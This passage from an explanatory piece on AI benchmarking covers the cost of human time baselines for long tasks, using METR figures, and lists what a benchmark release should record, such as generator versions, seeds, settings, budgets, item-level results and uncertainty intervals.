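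Human baselines can cost more than all of this. One group of people can take a fixed test once, but a difficulty scale based on human time needs people to complete tasks at every level, and each harder level takes longer. Three successful attempts at each of the 31 longest tasks METR had in January would have taken at least 744 hours, or about $74,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. If the tasks took 40 hours each, the attempts would cost $372,000, not counting failed ones. This is probably why METR has relied on estimates for most of its longest tasks.

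Adjustable difficulty is clearly worthwhile for short tasks that a program can generate and check. For tasks that take an expert days, someone still has to build each task and find out how long it takes, and a setting that lengthens the tasks makes every later measurement more expensive.

### What a release should record

A later tester can link new results to old ones only if the original release contains enough detail to repeat part of the test. It should record the following:

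- Generator and verifier version: a corrected bug can change which items the program produces or which answers it accepts.
- Seeds: a seed is the number that starts the program's random choices, and the same version of the program with the same seed should reproduce the same items. The owner can keep the seeds private until the test retires and publish a digital fingerprint of the items in the meantime. Storing the items as well protects against changes in other software that the generator uses.
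- Settings: the list should include those the tester left alone, such as the ratio of clauses to variables.
- Budgets and set-up: these include the exact model version, prompt, scaffold, tools, token limit, number of rounds and attempts per item, along with how many answers the limits cut off.
- Results at each setting: the number of successes and attempts, preferably item by item, lets others refit the scale. A single average does not.
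- Links: the release should say which settings are anchors, which older models took the new test, and whether any developer could have trained on the anchors.
- Uncertainty: each threshold or ability score needs an interval that includes the error in the difficulty estimates. If the scale uses human times, the release should also say which ones are measurements and which are guesses.

If a model succeeds more than half the time at the hardest setting, the release should report its 50% threshold as "above" that setting and leave out the number from the fitted curve.
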